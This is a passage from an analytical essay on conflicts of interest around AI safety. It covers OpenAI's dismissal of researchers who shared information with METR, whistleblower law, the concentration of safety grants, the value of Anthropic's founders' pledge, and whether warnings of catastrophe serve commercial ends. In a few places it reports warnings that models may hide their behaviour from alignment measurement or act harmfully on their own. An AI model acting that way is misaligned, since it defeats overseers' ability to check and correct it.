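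In its statements on 1 and 9 October, OpenAI didn't specify what information the three had shared or with whom. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Bloomberg* report that some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. Rumours inside OpenAI also linked the three to a leak to *The Information* about the company's Astra model, and to the sharing of a board-level memo. They deny being the source of the leak. They say nobody raised the memo with them, and call the allegation a mistaken assumption.

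Employers have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. They may have to protect a secret or the privacy of the people involved, and they could be sued over a mistake. But OpenAI could have told the three in private exactly which rules they had broken, and Korbak says it gave him no more details. The researchers took the greater risk, because they gave specific accounts that OpenAI could disprove if they were false. They also have reputations to protect, though, and an outsider can't tell what they may have left out.

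They also say that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak. This fear is plausible even if the dismissals were justified. Suppose the offence was sending an evaluator a diagram of OpenAI's servers. An engineer who knows this can still discuss a model's behaviour with METR, but one who knows only that people who worked with METR lost their jobs may avoid talking to METR altogether. No published survey of OpenAI's staff shows how common such fear is. At least some staff were willing to speak before the dismissals, when 394 of them signed a petition about pacing the development of AI.

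Korbak and colleagues also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened, and in mid-November OpenAI named METR as one of four outside evaluators that would work inside the company.

### Whom a California employee may tell

Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, doubted that they would count as whistleblowers under the law. Nolan quotes him explaining that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company, but not those who go to the press or to a private group such as METR.

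California's general whistleblower law also covers only suspected violations of the law. Since January 2026, SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, has protected reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, and reports that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

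But according to Sayidali and colleagues, to qualify, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen only the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met this threshold. SB 53 also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to discover a danger while making a model faster, as the fictional Ines did with her invoices, might have no protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

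The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the US Congress, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security without having to show that it was catastrophic. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and PolicySoup's page tracking the bill lists it as still in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. The amendment was still pending in August.

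| Whom the employee tells | California's general law | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government authority | Protects reports of suspected illegality | Protects reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53 | Protects reports of substantial danger or breaches of federal law |
| A manager or colleague who can investigate | Same | Same | Same |
| A private evaluator such as METR | No protection | No protection | No protection |
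| The press or the public | No protection | No protection | No protection |

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill of the same name but identifies several weaknesses. An employee reporting a danger would also have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately. Because the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, the company could point to almost any response as a defence. The bill would not cover METR's staff if they found something alarming at OpenAI, because they don't work for OpenAI. An employer couldn't enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but the agreement might still deter people from reporting. American securities rules address that problem by forbidding companies to impede reports to the regulator.

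Even a protected employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. California makes such cases easier by presuming retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut the presumption. It doesn't help an employee whose only report was to a private group.

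### Is the gap for private groups right?

Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private groups. He gave no reasons in the post that Nolan quotes, but there are good ones. A government agency answers to elected officials and has a legal duty to protect the information it receives. A private group might leak the information, publish it to please its donors or employ someone who later joins a competitor. A general right to tell private groups would also help an employee take trade secrets to a rival by describing them as a safety concern. Companies might then invite fewer evaluators and tell their own safety staff less.

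A regulator may not have anyone who understands a technical warning about a model's reasoning, while METR does. If only the company can authorise disclosures to METR, it controls much of what METR can find. The 2024 letter called for a channel to an independent organisation partly for this reason.

The case for the gap is convincing for private groups in general, but much weaker for an evaluator that the company has brought in and bound to confidentiality. A law could protect staff who give such an evaluator information relevant to its investigation, and still let the company dismiss someone who sends the evaluator unrelated secrets. A rule like that might have helped Korbak, but probably not Balesni, who was dealing with people at other companies.

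Gitau and colleagues would go further by protecting employees who go public if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. They concede that such protection would be unprecedented in the United States, though some other countries have it. Under their proposal, as in the 2024 letter, the employee would have to judge whether other channels had failed, but a court could later decide whether that judgement was reasonable.

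### Silence that is bought, threatened or chosen

Suppose Ines is leaving her company with $900,000 in vested shares and wants to warn customers that its AI agent sometimes pays the wrong account. If the company offers her an extra $50,000 to keep quiet, she can refuse and be no worse off than before. Anthropic's severance agreements worked this way, though a payment like that is hard to turn down for someone who has just lost a job.

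A company is threatening a departing employee if it says it will cancel her $900,000 in shares unless she signs an agreement to stay silent. Threats can silence far more people than payments can, because they cost the company so little. Paying 300 former employees $50,000 each for their silence would cost $15 million, while threatening to take their shares costs nothing as long as they all sign. OpenAI's exit papers made this kind of threat. Fear of dismissal also silences current staff, and can do so even if the company never intended it.

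Ines might also stay silent even if nobody has offered her anything or threatened her. She may expect the news to cut the share price by 10%, which would cost her $90,000 and cost her former colleagues, some of whom are her friends, a tenth of their holdings. She may convince herself that the flaw is too rare to mention.

Staff at the leading AI companies have a lot of equity at stake. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000 before any rise in value. Nobody has measured how often equity keeps people quiet, and Kokotajlo's refusal shows that it doesn't always. A ban on non-disparagement agreements would free people whose silence a company has bought or obtained by threatening their shares, and a whistleblower law can protect some of those who fear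 dismissal. Neither would help Ines if she stays quiet to protect the value of her shares, because a fall in the share price isn't retaliation.

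## Grants and shares in existential-risk work

Most people who study AI's dangers outside AI companies work for nonprofits and have no shares to protect. They depend on grants, mostly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The next big source of grants is likely to be Anthropic's shares, which would give many who scrutinise the company a reason to want it to prosper.

### Coefficient Giving's share

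The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving made $409 million in AI grants in 2025, which was 72% of the total of about $566 million from all the funders it lists. The estimate adds up the published grants from two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). Coefficient's share would be 67% if none of the second fund's money went to AI, or 69% using Coefficient's own total of $351 million. The share could also be higher than 72%, because Coefficient doesn't publish all its grants.

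Coefficient's expected share for 2026 is 54%, even though it plans to more than double its spending. The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its grants for this work. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62%. These figures leave out governments and the safety teams inside AI companies.

Moskovitz also gives through other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, recommended $63 million in grants in its main 2026 round, and Moskovitz is paying $29 million of that. Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by a member of its staff. If a new donor follows that advice, a group that Coefficient has turned down is no better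 off.

Coefficient Giving acknowledged in October 2025 that it and Good Ventures supplied "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and said other funders could correct its blind spots. It also said that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. They can't all achieve this while one source supplies around 70% of the total.

### Silence without an instruction

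*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a dominant funder to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, where a seller who offends that buyer has no one else to sell to.

Suppose that Tomasz, the fictional research director who found an error in a foundation's figures, spends $2 million a year and gets $1.4 million of it from that foundation. He wants to criticise an AI company whose founders are friends of the foundation's staff, and he thinks there is a 5% chance that he would lose the grant if he did. He would then have to close his group, all for an article that may change nothing. If ten foundations each gave him $200,000, he could lose one grant and carry on. His 5% estimate may be far too high, but he can't find out without publishing. If the other grantees make the same guess and also stay silent, nobody will learn how the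 foundation would have reacted.

Refusals are also hard to interpret. According to the recruitment post, groups Coefficient thinks well of can still lack funding because it funded them recently, sees better uses for additional money, or hasn't had time to look at them. If a group loses a grant after criticising somebody, the group and everyone who hears about it could think it was punished when Coefficient hadn't had time to consider it.

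Oliver Habryka made a stronger complaint on LessWrong in late 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, would never ask grantees to avoid controversy, because asking would embarrass it. Instead, he wrote, groups that didn't avoid controversy on their own would get less and less money. He said it wouldn't fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", or groups that wanted to study whether AI systems have feelings. Open Philanthropy had announced that it was withdrawing from some cause areas, but according to Habryka, a group with the wrong associations lost all its funding, however good its work in other areas was.

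Habryka also said that METR and ARC, another research group, mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to stay independent, so they took a large part of what other donors gave. He said this left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy. He labelled much of this speculation and was confident only of the broad trends. His list of organisations that could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money included his own.

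Open Philanthropy recommends grants and Good Ventures decides whether to pay for them. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy, said Good Ventures had told his team that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, but that the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka claimed. His team passed such proposals to other donors, and he said good proposals were scarcer than money. He explained this only after a commenter noticed that his original post, meant to correct misconceptions, hadn't mentioned Good Ventures. Moskovitz had written earlier that year that reputation was only part of the reason he narrowed his giving, and that controversial grants also used up energy and attention, which he had less of than money.

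Some funding gaps have causes other than controversy. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a post from the same period, notes that many think tanks outside the United States don't want to seem influenced by an American organisation, and that foundations can't legally fund political campaigns.

Both sides agree that one couple's preferences rule out funding for some work, but they disagree about how much. Later grants suggest that Habryka was too pessimistic or that the policy has loosened. He guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get the money, but Coefficient has since granted it more than $70 million over two years. In July 2026 Habryka launched a funding platform, Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz was one of its first donors.

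### Sam Bankman-Fried and 80,000 Hours

Until FTX collapsed in November 2022, effective altruism had a second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. Ten weeks before the collapse, a pseudonymous critic entered an essay about him in a contest for criticisms of the movement. The essay's main example was 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that had written very favourably about him. The critic argued that 80,000 Hours had a conflict of interest "almost by definition", because Bankman-Fried was funding the movement it belonged to.

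80,000 Hours wrote openly about Bankman-Fried's giving in its profile of him, since he was its model of someone who earns a fortune in order to donate it. But the critic had never seen anyone in the movement say the donations were a reason to doubt the praise. Readers learned about the gifts as evidence of his character, though the gifts also affected how far they should trust the profile.

The critic argued in the essay that the incentive existed and nobody was managing it, whether or not it had changed what anyone wrote. The critic didn't predict the fraud, and a warning label on the profile wouldn't have exposed it. The essay won no prize, but one judge recommended it for pointing out an important risk. The critic also admitted having an incentive to avoid annoying the jury, which probably consisted of effective altruists. After the collapse, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had presented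 Bankman-Fried as a positive example and said it no longer endorsed doing so.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, later wrote that having only two major funders had made it harder to speak out about Bankman-Fried. If one funder had attacked the other, or nudged grantees away from it, this would have looked territorial without very strong evidence. In 2018 Karnofsky had heard accusations that Bankman-Fried left people confused or misled, though nothing nearly as bad as what came out later. He looked into them and never concluded that he should say anything in public. With hindsight, he wished he had thought harder about whether to distance the movement from Bankman-Fried.

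A commenter on the essay replied that every source of money brings some conflict of interest, but the conflict matters mainly when the donor's business overlaps with the charity's subject. For example, a kidney charity can safely take money from a social media company. By that standard, cryptocurrency money was a modest problem for people who wrote about malaria or AI, but money from an AI company's shares is a much bigger problem for people who write about AI.

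### What Anthropic's leaders said about effective altruism

In March 2025, *WIRED* quoted Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and that she thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

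A post on the Effective Altruism Forum soon accused them of playing down strong ties to the movement. Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the movement's pledge to give away a tenth of one's income, and Askell was the 67th. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were all early investors. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. The post's author thought Anthropic had decided to distance itself because the movement had a bad reputation in some circles, and trusted the company less as a result.

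One of the harsher commenters quoted Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's wedding website from 2017, which said that they were "both excited about effective altruism". Someone else defended her, arguing that she could honestly decline to identify with a community whatever she had thought ten years earlier, and that the complaint rested on 44 quoted words. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist found the quotations misleading in isolation and wished the company were less evasive, but he thought it was hard for anyone to look good when a journalist picks out their worst lines.

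The employee's view seems about right. Askell's remark makes the ties to the movement sound much looser than they were. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. But the quotations did little to mislead the public, because *WIRED* described Karnofsky's role in the movement right beside them. Two remarks in one article are also too few to establish a policy.

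### What the founders' pledge is worth

Anthropic's seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), so their pledge to give away 80% covers about 1.35 billion shares. The table multiplies that number by the share price at different times. The last two prices come from *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

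| When | Share price | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November 2026 | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| Close, 23 November | $87.64 | $118 billion |
| Record high, morning of 4 December | $124.17 | $168 billion |
| 9:47 the same morning | $114.44 | $155 billion |

The fall on 4 December cut the pledge's value by about $13 billion, roughly what Coefficient would spend on AI in 13 years at its 2026 rate. In March, when Anthropic was still private, Transformer had valued the whole pledge at $37.8 billion.

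These sums assume that the founders still own every share they held at the time of the filing, that they could sell at the quoted price, and that all seven will keep their promise, which isn't binding. Selling a billion shares would probably push the price down. The founders also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering, though Canelakes reports that they can sell some after about 180 days.

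Giving the shares away wouldn't end the founders' influence over the company. As a group they control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Sataua reports that each founder who retains 2% of their original holding keeps a say in how the group votes.

### A stake without a share

One commenter on the 2025 post argued that the movement itself now had a conflict of interest. Its members believe that people who share their values hold enormous wealth in Anthropic, and hope those people will spend it on the movement's causes. That gives members a reason to go easy on Anthropic, be extra hard on OpenAI or favour laws that suit Anthropic.

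Suppose Nadia owns no shares and runs a nonprofit that studies AI risk. She expects Anthropic's founders to give 5% of their pledge to such work, and her group to receive 0.5% of that. At $114.44 a share, she would expect the group to receive about $39 million. If a strict new law cut the share price by 10%, she would expect it to receive $3.9 million less, but she would still have nothing to declare on a form that asked about her shareholdings.

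Nadia gains little by protecting the share price, since she is unlikely to move it by herself. She has more to fear from offending the people who will decide where the gifts go, some of whom she may know socially. Even if she ignores all this, a company that dislikes her findings can point to the money she hopes to receive. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has recognised the problem. He led the latest version of the company's policy on managing dangerous models, which requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. According to Transformer, he wrote that employees "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

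Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic as an early investor. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it pays for work on AI.

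In October 2026, Coefficient adopted an arrangement for new investments that reduces the potential for conflicts of interest. When it and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, which has no role in AI policy.

Coefficient's staff could also have turned PauseAI US down because they disagree with its strategy. Muehlhauser has written that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should make that case "loudly and repeatedly". But he also thinks most practical progress has come from people working behind the scenes for years, and a grantmaker who believes that will fund few protests. Even if that belief is sincere, it suits Anthropic, and it could shape the field in the way Holman and Bruner described, since the groups that share it will grow faster.

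Some groups refuse money that would compromise them. METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Astralis Foundation, a funder that expects to give about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees. In March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from employees of those companies. Tallinn is an alternative funder to Moskovitz, but both were early investors in Anthropic, so they have had the same conflict of interest.

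Some grantees do criticise Anthropic. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, printed Elmore's accusation and disclosed the funding in the same article. Matt Reardon, whom Open Philanthropy had funded, was among those who publicly criticised the *WIRED* quotations. Muehlhauser posted a list of staff and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies, though it wrongly included two journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. These examples show that criticism is possible, but not how many other grantees considered it and kept quiet.

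### Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's disclosures

Karnofsky disclosed his conflict of interest in 2023, when he was considering work on safety standards for AI companies. He wrote that his wife was Anthropic's president and had worked at OpenAI. He said she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge wasn't legally binding, and had made no such pledge about her OpenAI equity. He also said that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict, and that he might decide he couldn't work in the area. When a reader pointed out that a later post didn't mention her shares, he added a mention of them and explained that he had expected people to assume she had some. He declined to say how many because he thought readers didn't need the number.

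The size of the founders' holdings is now public. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $114.44 a share, Daniela Amodei's would be worth about $27 billion, and the fifth she hasn't pledged about $5.5 billion. Karnofsky was more open than most people in his position, but readers who knew about the pledge could easily have underestimated how much his family would keep.

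Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. When he published a long explanation of the move, a commenter asked why someone whose judgement might count against a model's release would accept shares that could lose value as a result. Carlsmith agreed that the problem was real, and that equity could bias people or simply give them interests that differ from the world's. He said he was accepting it anyway, at least for now. He might give a lot of it away, but he also wanted security, freedom to choose his later work, and money for his family and perhaps for raising children.

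Carlsmith was unsure what the general rule should be. AI companies could pay everyone in cash, or pay only their safety staff in cash and keep their total pay the same. If safety staff gave up their equity and got nothing in return, fewer good researchers would choose safety work. Another Anthropic employee said he never noticed his equity affecting what he argued for inside the company. Somebody replied that people often don't notice their own motivated reasoning. Others thought that spending every day with colleagues who believe in the company distorts judgement more than owning shares does, and that Carlsmith would face this even if he were paid in cash.

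Carlsmith also wrote that Anthropic had "a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in" the extinction or disempowerment of humanity, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Such statements don't obviously raise the value of Anthropic's shares. He negotiated the right to keep writing about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there. He had published his views on AI risk at length before he owned any equity, so readers can compare them with his later writing.

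### Predictions about Anthropic's money

An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2026 argued that the effective altruism movement sent people into AI companies, the companies made them rich, and their money is now flowing back to the groups that are supposed to watch those companies. It said that nobody needs to plan this for it to happen. The essay made three predictions for the next five years and said that none would be decisive on its own.

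The first prediction was that money from Anthropic's shares would grow to more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits. That probably hasn't happened yet. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation account for about two thirds of the bulletin's expected total for 2026, so even if every other dollar came from Anthropic's shares, the proportion would be about 33%. But that total excludes employees' direct gifts, and some of Coefficient's money could in principle come from the couple's old stake. If other funding stays at its 2026 level, Anthropic's shareholders would have to give about $1.2 billion a year to reach 40%. The founders could do that by giving 0.8% of their pledge each year, so the prediction could easily come true soon after they are free to sell.

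The second was that groups calling for binding limits on AI would grow more slowly than the rest. Nobody seems to have sorted the groups by whether they call for such limits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a rough indicator, because Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Its giving rose by about 80% in 2026, while Coefficient expects to grow by about 140%. But the fund also supports a lot of other work, and nearly all of its growth came from Moskovitz.

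The third was that METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it found government or other outside money. Slower growth would be hard to interpret even with everyone's financial accounts, because METR turns down some of the money in question. Its own rules could make it fall behind even if no donor avoided it.

The author also said the worry would be proved wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and nonprofits' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. Whether the first condition holds today depends on whether Moskovitz's Facebook fortune counts as industry money, since Facebook's parent company, Meta, now builds AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

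## Warnings of catastrophe before a share offering

On 8 September 2026, ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had quit the company. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Some critics think such warnings are good for business. If so, the public record on existential risk may be too gloomy, and Anthropic had an unusually strong reason that autumn to make it gloomier.

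### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed

Coxon's main claim was about what insiders think, so other insiders could confirm or deny it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was "correct" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’: U.S. lawmakers call for new rules* (2026). He put the chance above 10% within the decade. The State of AI, a news site, quoted him as adding that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years.

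Three people can't represent the views of thousands of colleagues, but Hubinger's agreement is strong evidence of what insiders believe because he is senior and was still employed there. It doesn't show that those beliefs are correct, and a journalist at Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had offered too little evidence for the danger itself.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he left, according to Solender. He had worked there for only four months, and startups commonly make new staff wait a year for their first shares, so he may not yet have owned the shares he gave up. At the median pay reported for Anthropic's engineers, four months of equity would be worth roughly $80,000 to $105,000, far less than the nearly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. But Coxon also gave up everything he would have earned by staying. If he kept any shares from an earlier job at OpenAI,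 he would have a financial reason to attack Anthropic, but that wouldn't explain his post very well, because he accused both companies of racing ahead irresponsibly.

Reuters found that the reaction in Congress was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from AI company staff. Dozens of members called for action, most of them Democrats, though a few Republicans joined them, including Senator Ted Cruz. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Republican leaders of both chambers showed little urgency. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

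Coxon also had good timing. Fortune (2026) points out that earlier departures from OpenAI, such as Ilya Sutskever's and Jan Leike's in 2024, came before the public had turned against data centres. By September 2026, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building them quickly.

Within days, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He said that if this gave alignment research an extra year or two, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed.

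### The argument that alarm pays

One version of the argument is that warnings of catastrophe advertise the product, because anything that could end the world must be very powerful and investors like powerful products. The State of AI says Anthropic had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, because the subject set it apart from its competitors. The other version is about regulation. In RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a dean at the University of Baltimore, argues that the costs of audits and licences shut out smaller firms. He writes that strict regulation seems to protect a company as rich as Anthropic from competition more than it restrains it.

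Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei on 5 October to criticise his "alarmist approach". The letter quoted Coxon and Hubinger, and cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Moreno couldn't understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He wanted Amodei to talk more about national security.

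In the passages that Stan quotes, Moreno complains that frightening people is inconsistent with selling them shares. People often group Moreno with those who call the warnings a sales pitch, but that is a different complaint. Anyone who calls them a sales pitch has to explain why the prospect of extinction would attract a buyer.

One possible explanation is that buyers hear the part about power and ignore the rest. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", a claim that could also be used to sell the technology. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, describes AI's enormous risk and potential together as, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. She adds that the company courts business customers by emphasising safety.

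A reputation for safety helps Anthropic only if customers think its models are safer than other companies'. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence undermines that belief. A marketing department would be unlikely to approve such an admission two months before a share sale.

Anthropic's stock closed 17% above the offer price on its first day, even though the company had warned investors of existential risk, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warning didn't deter enough buyers to make the sale fail, but the price doesn't show that it attracted any, since buyers had many other reasons to invest, such as the company's rapid growth. A better test would compare the price just before and just after an unexpected warning, which nobody could do while the company was private.

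Sheehan's premise about regulation is sound as general economics. Moreno's letter mentions a valuation of close to $2 trillion, about 42 times revenue, which implies revenue of about $48 billion a year. If complying with a new law cost $10 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.02% of its revenue, while a startup with revenue of $50 million would pay 20%.

But legislators know this too, and California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The startup in the example would escape the main duties under SB 53, and probably wouldn't have trained a model expensive enough for SB 1047. Rules like these mostly burden Anthropic and a few competitors that can also afford to comply, so they do little to keep new companies out.

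Anthropic has also tried to make rules lighter. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, says that it opposed SB 1047 and endorsed the much weaker SB 53. However, its opposition to SB 1047, which it stated in July 2024, later softened. After legislators made some of the changes it wanted, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This record fits a company that wants rules it can accept, whether for selfish reasons or because it sincerely thinks bad rules would do harm, but not one that wants the strictest rules possible to crush its rivals.

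A pause would be even less useful to Anthropic as a barrier to competitors. It might preserve the company's lead over newcomers, but it could also stop the years of growth that investors are counting on when they pay 42 times revenue.

### What alarm costs

Others argue that money pushes companies to understate the danger, because alarm brings regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes says that if an AI agent causes harm, the company may face legal liability, tighter rules, higher security costs, slower launches and a loss of trust among business customers. But these problems would follow from an accident rather than a warning, and a company can also reduce them by admitting a problem early.

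Safety promises can also work against a company, because critics can quote them when demanding a pause. In August 2026, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He quoted promises that OpenAI and Meta had made the year before to stop development if their models became too dangerous, declared that AI had reached that point, and told all three companies to pause.

Anthropic had already lost customers over limits it placed on its models. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply chain risk, a decision Anthropic is fighting in court. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about extinction, so it shows only that a position on safety can cost a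 company sales.

The two arguments may apply to different kinds of statement. Warning that AI in general could be catastrophic does Anthropic little commercial harm, because the warning applies equally to its competitors, whereas reporting a dangerous flaw in Claude gives customers a reason to buy from somebody else. A company that follows its financial interest would therefore emphasise the dangers of AI in general and play down those of its own products. Anthropic doesn't follow this pattern consistently, since it publishes a good deal about its models' misbehaviour, but outsiders can't tell what it leaves out.

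### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its filing for the share sale on 26 October. Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in such a filing, or an important omission, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they checked the filing. Before it came out, The State of AI argued that these rules would force Anthropic to write down what it really believed.

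The law punishes a missing warning more readily than an unnecessary one, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. This limits how much a warning reveals about what the company believes. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's list at about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

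The filing does mention extinction, warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without enough safeguards. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), it also warns that models may "take harmful actions independently and at scale" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Rediff's *Anthropic's prospectus warns of AI's 'existential risks to humanity'* (2026) shows that the warning about existential risks was already in a draft that Anthropic had sent to a small group of partners in late September, so it wasn't a response to Moreno.

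| Subject | Public statements | October filing |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei has put the chance at 10–25%, and Hubinger above 10% within the decade | AI could pose existential risks, with no probability in that sentence |
| Timing | Amodei said that within 6 to 12 months AI might lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures |
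| Alignment | Hubinger said there was no plan yet for superintelligence | Anthropic's ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their behaviour |
| Slowing down | Amodei said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Anthropic won't slow down alone |

The estimates in the first row aren't quite comparable. Nolan describes Amodei's figure as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but the 25% that Moreno cites is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that people survive.

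The filing and the public statements name the same dangers, but the filing is vaguer about how likely they are and when they might happen. The description of Anthropic's position on slowing down comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He concluded that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and impersonally. In his view, Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company, so it played down both the danger and what it was willing to sacrifice for safety. As the second argument predicts, Anthropic was less alarming when it addressed prospective investors.

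Some of the difference, however, comes from the conventions of share offering filings. Companies rarely state the probability of a risk in them, and they describe each risk by what it could do to the business. A filing by a company that sincerely believed there was a 25% chance of catastrophe might look much the same.

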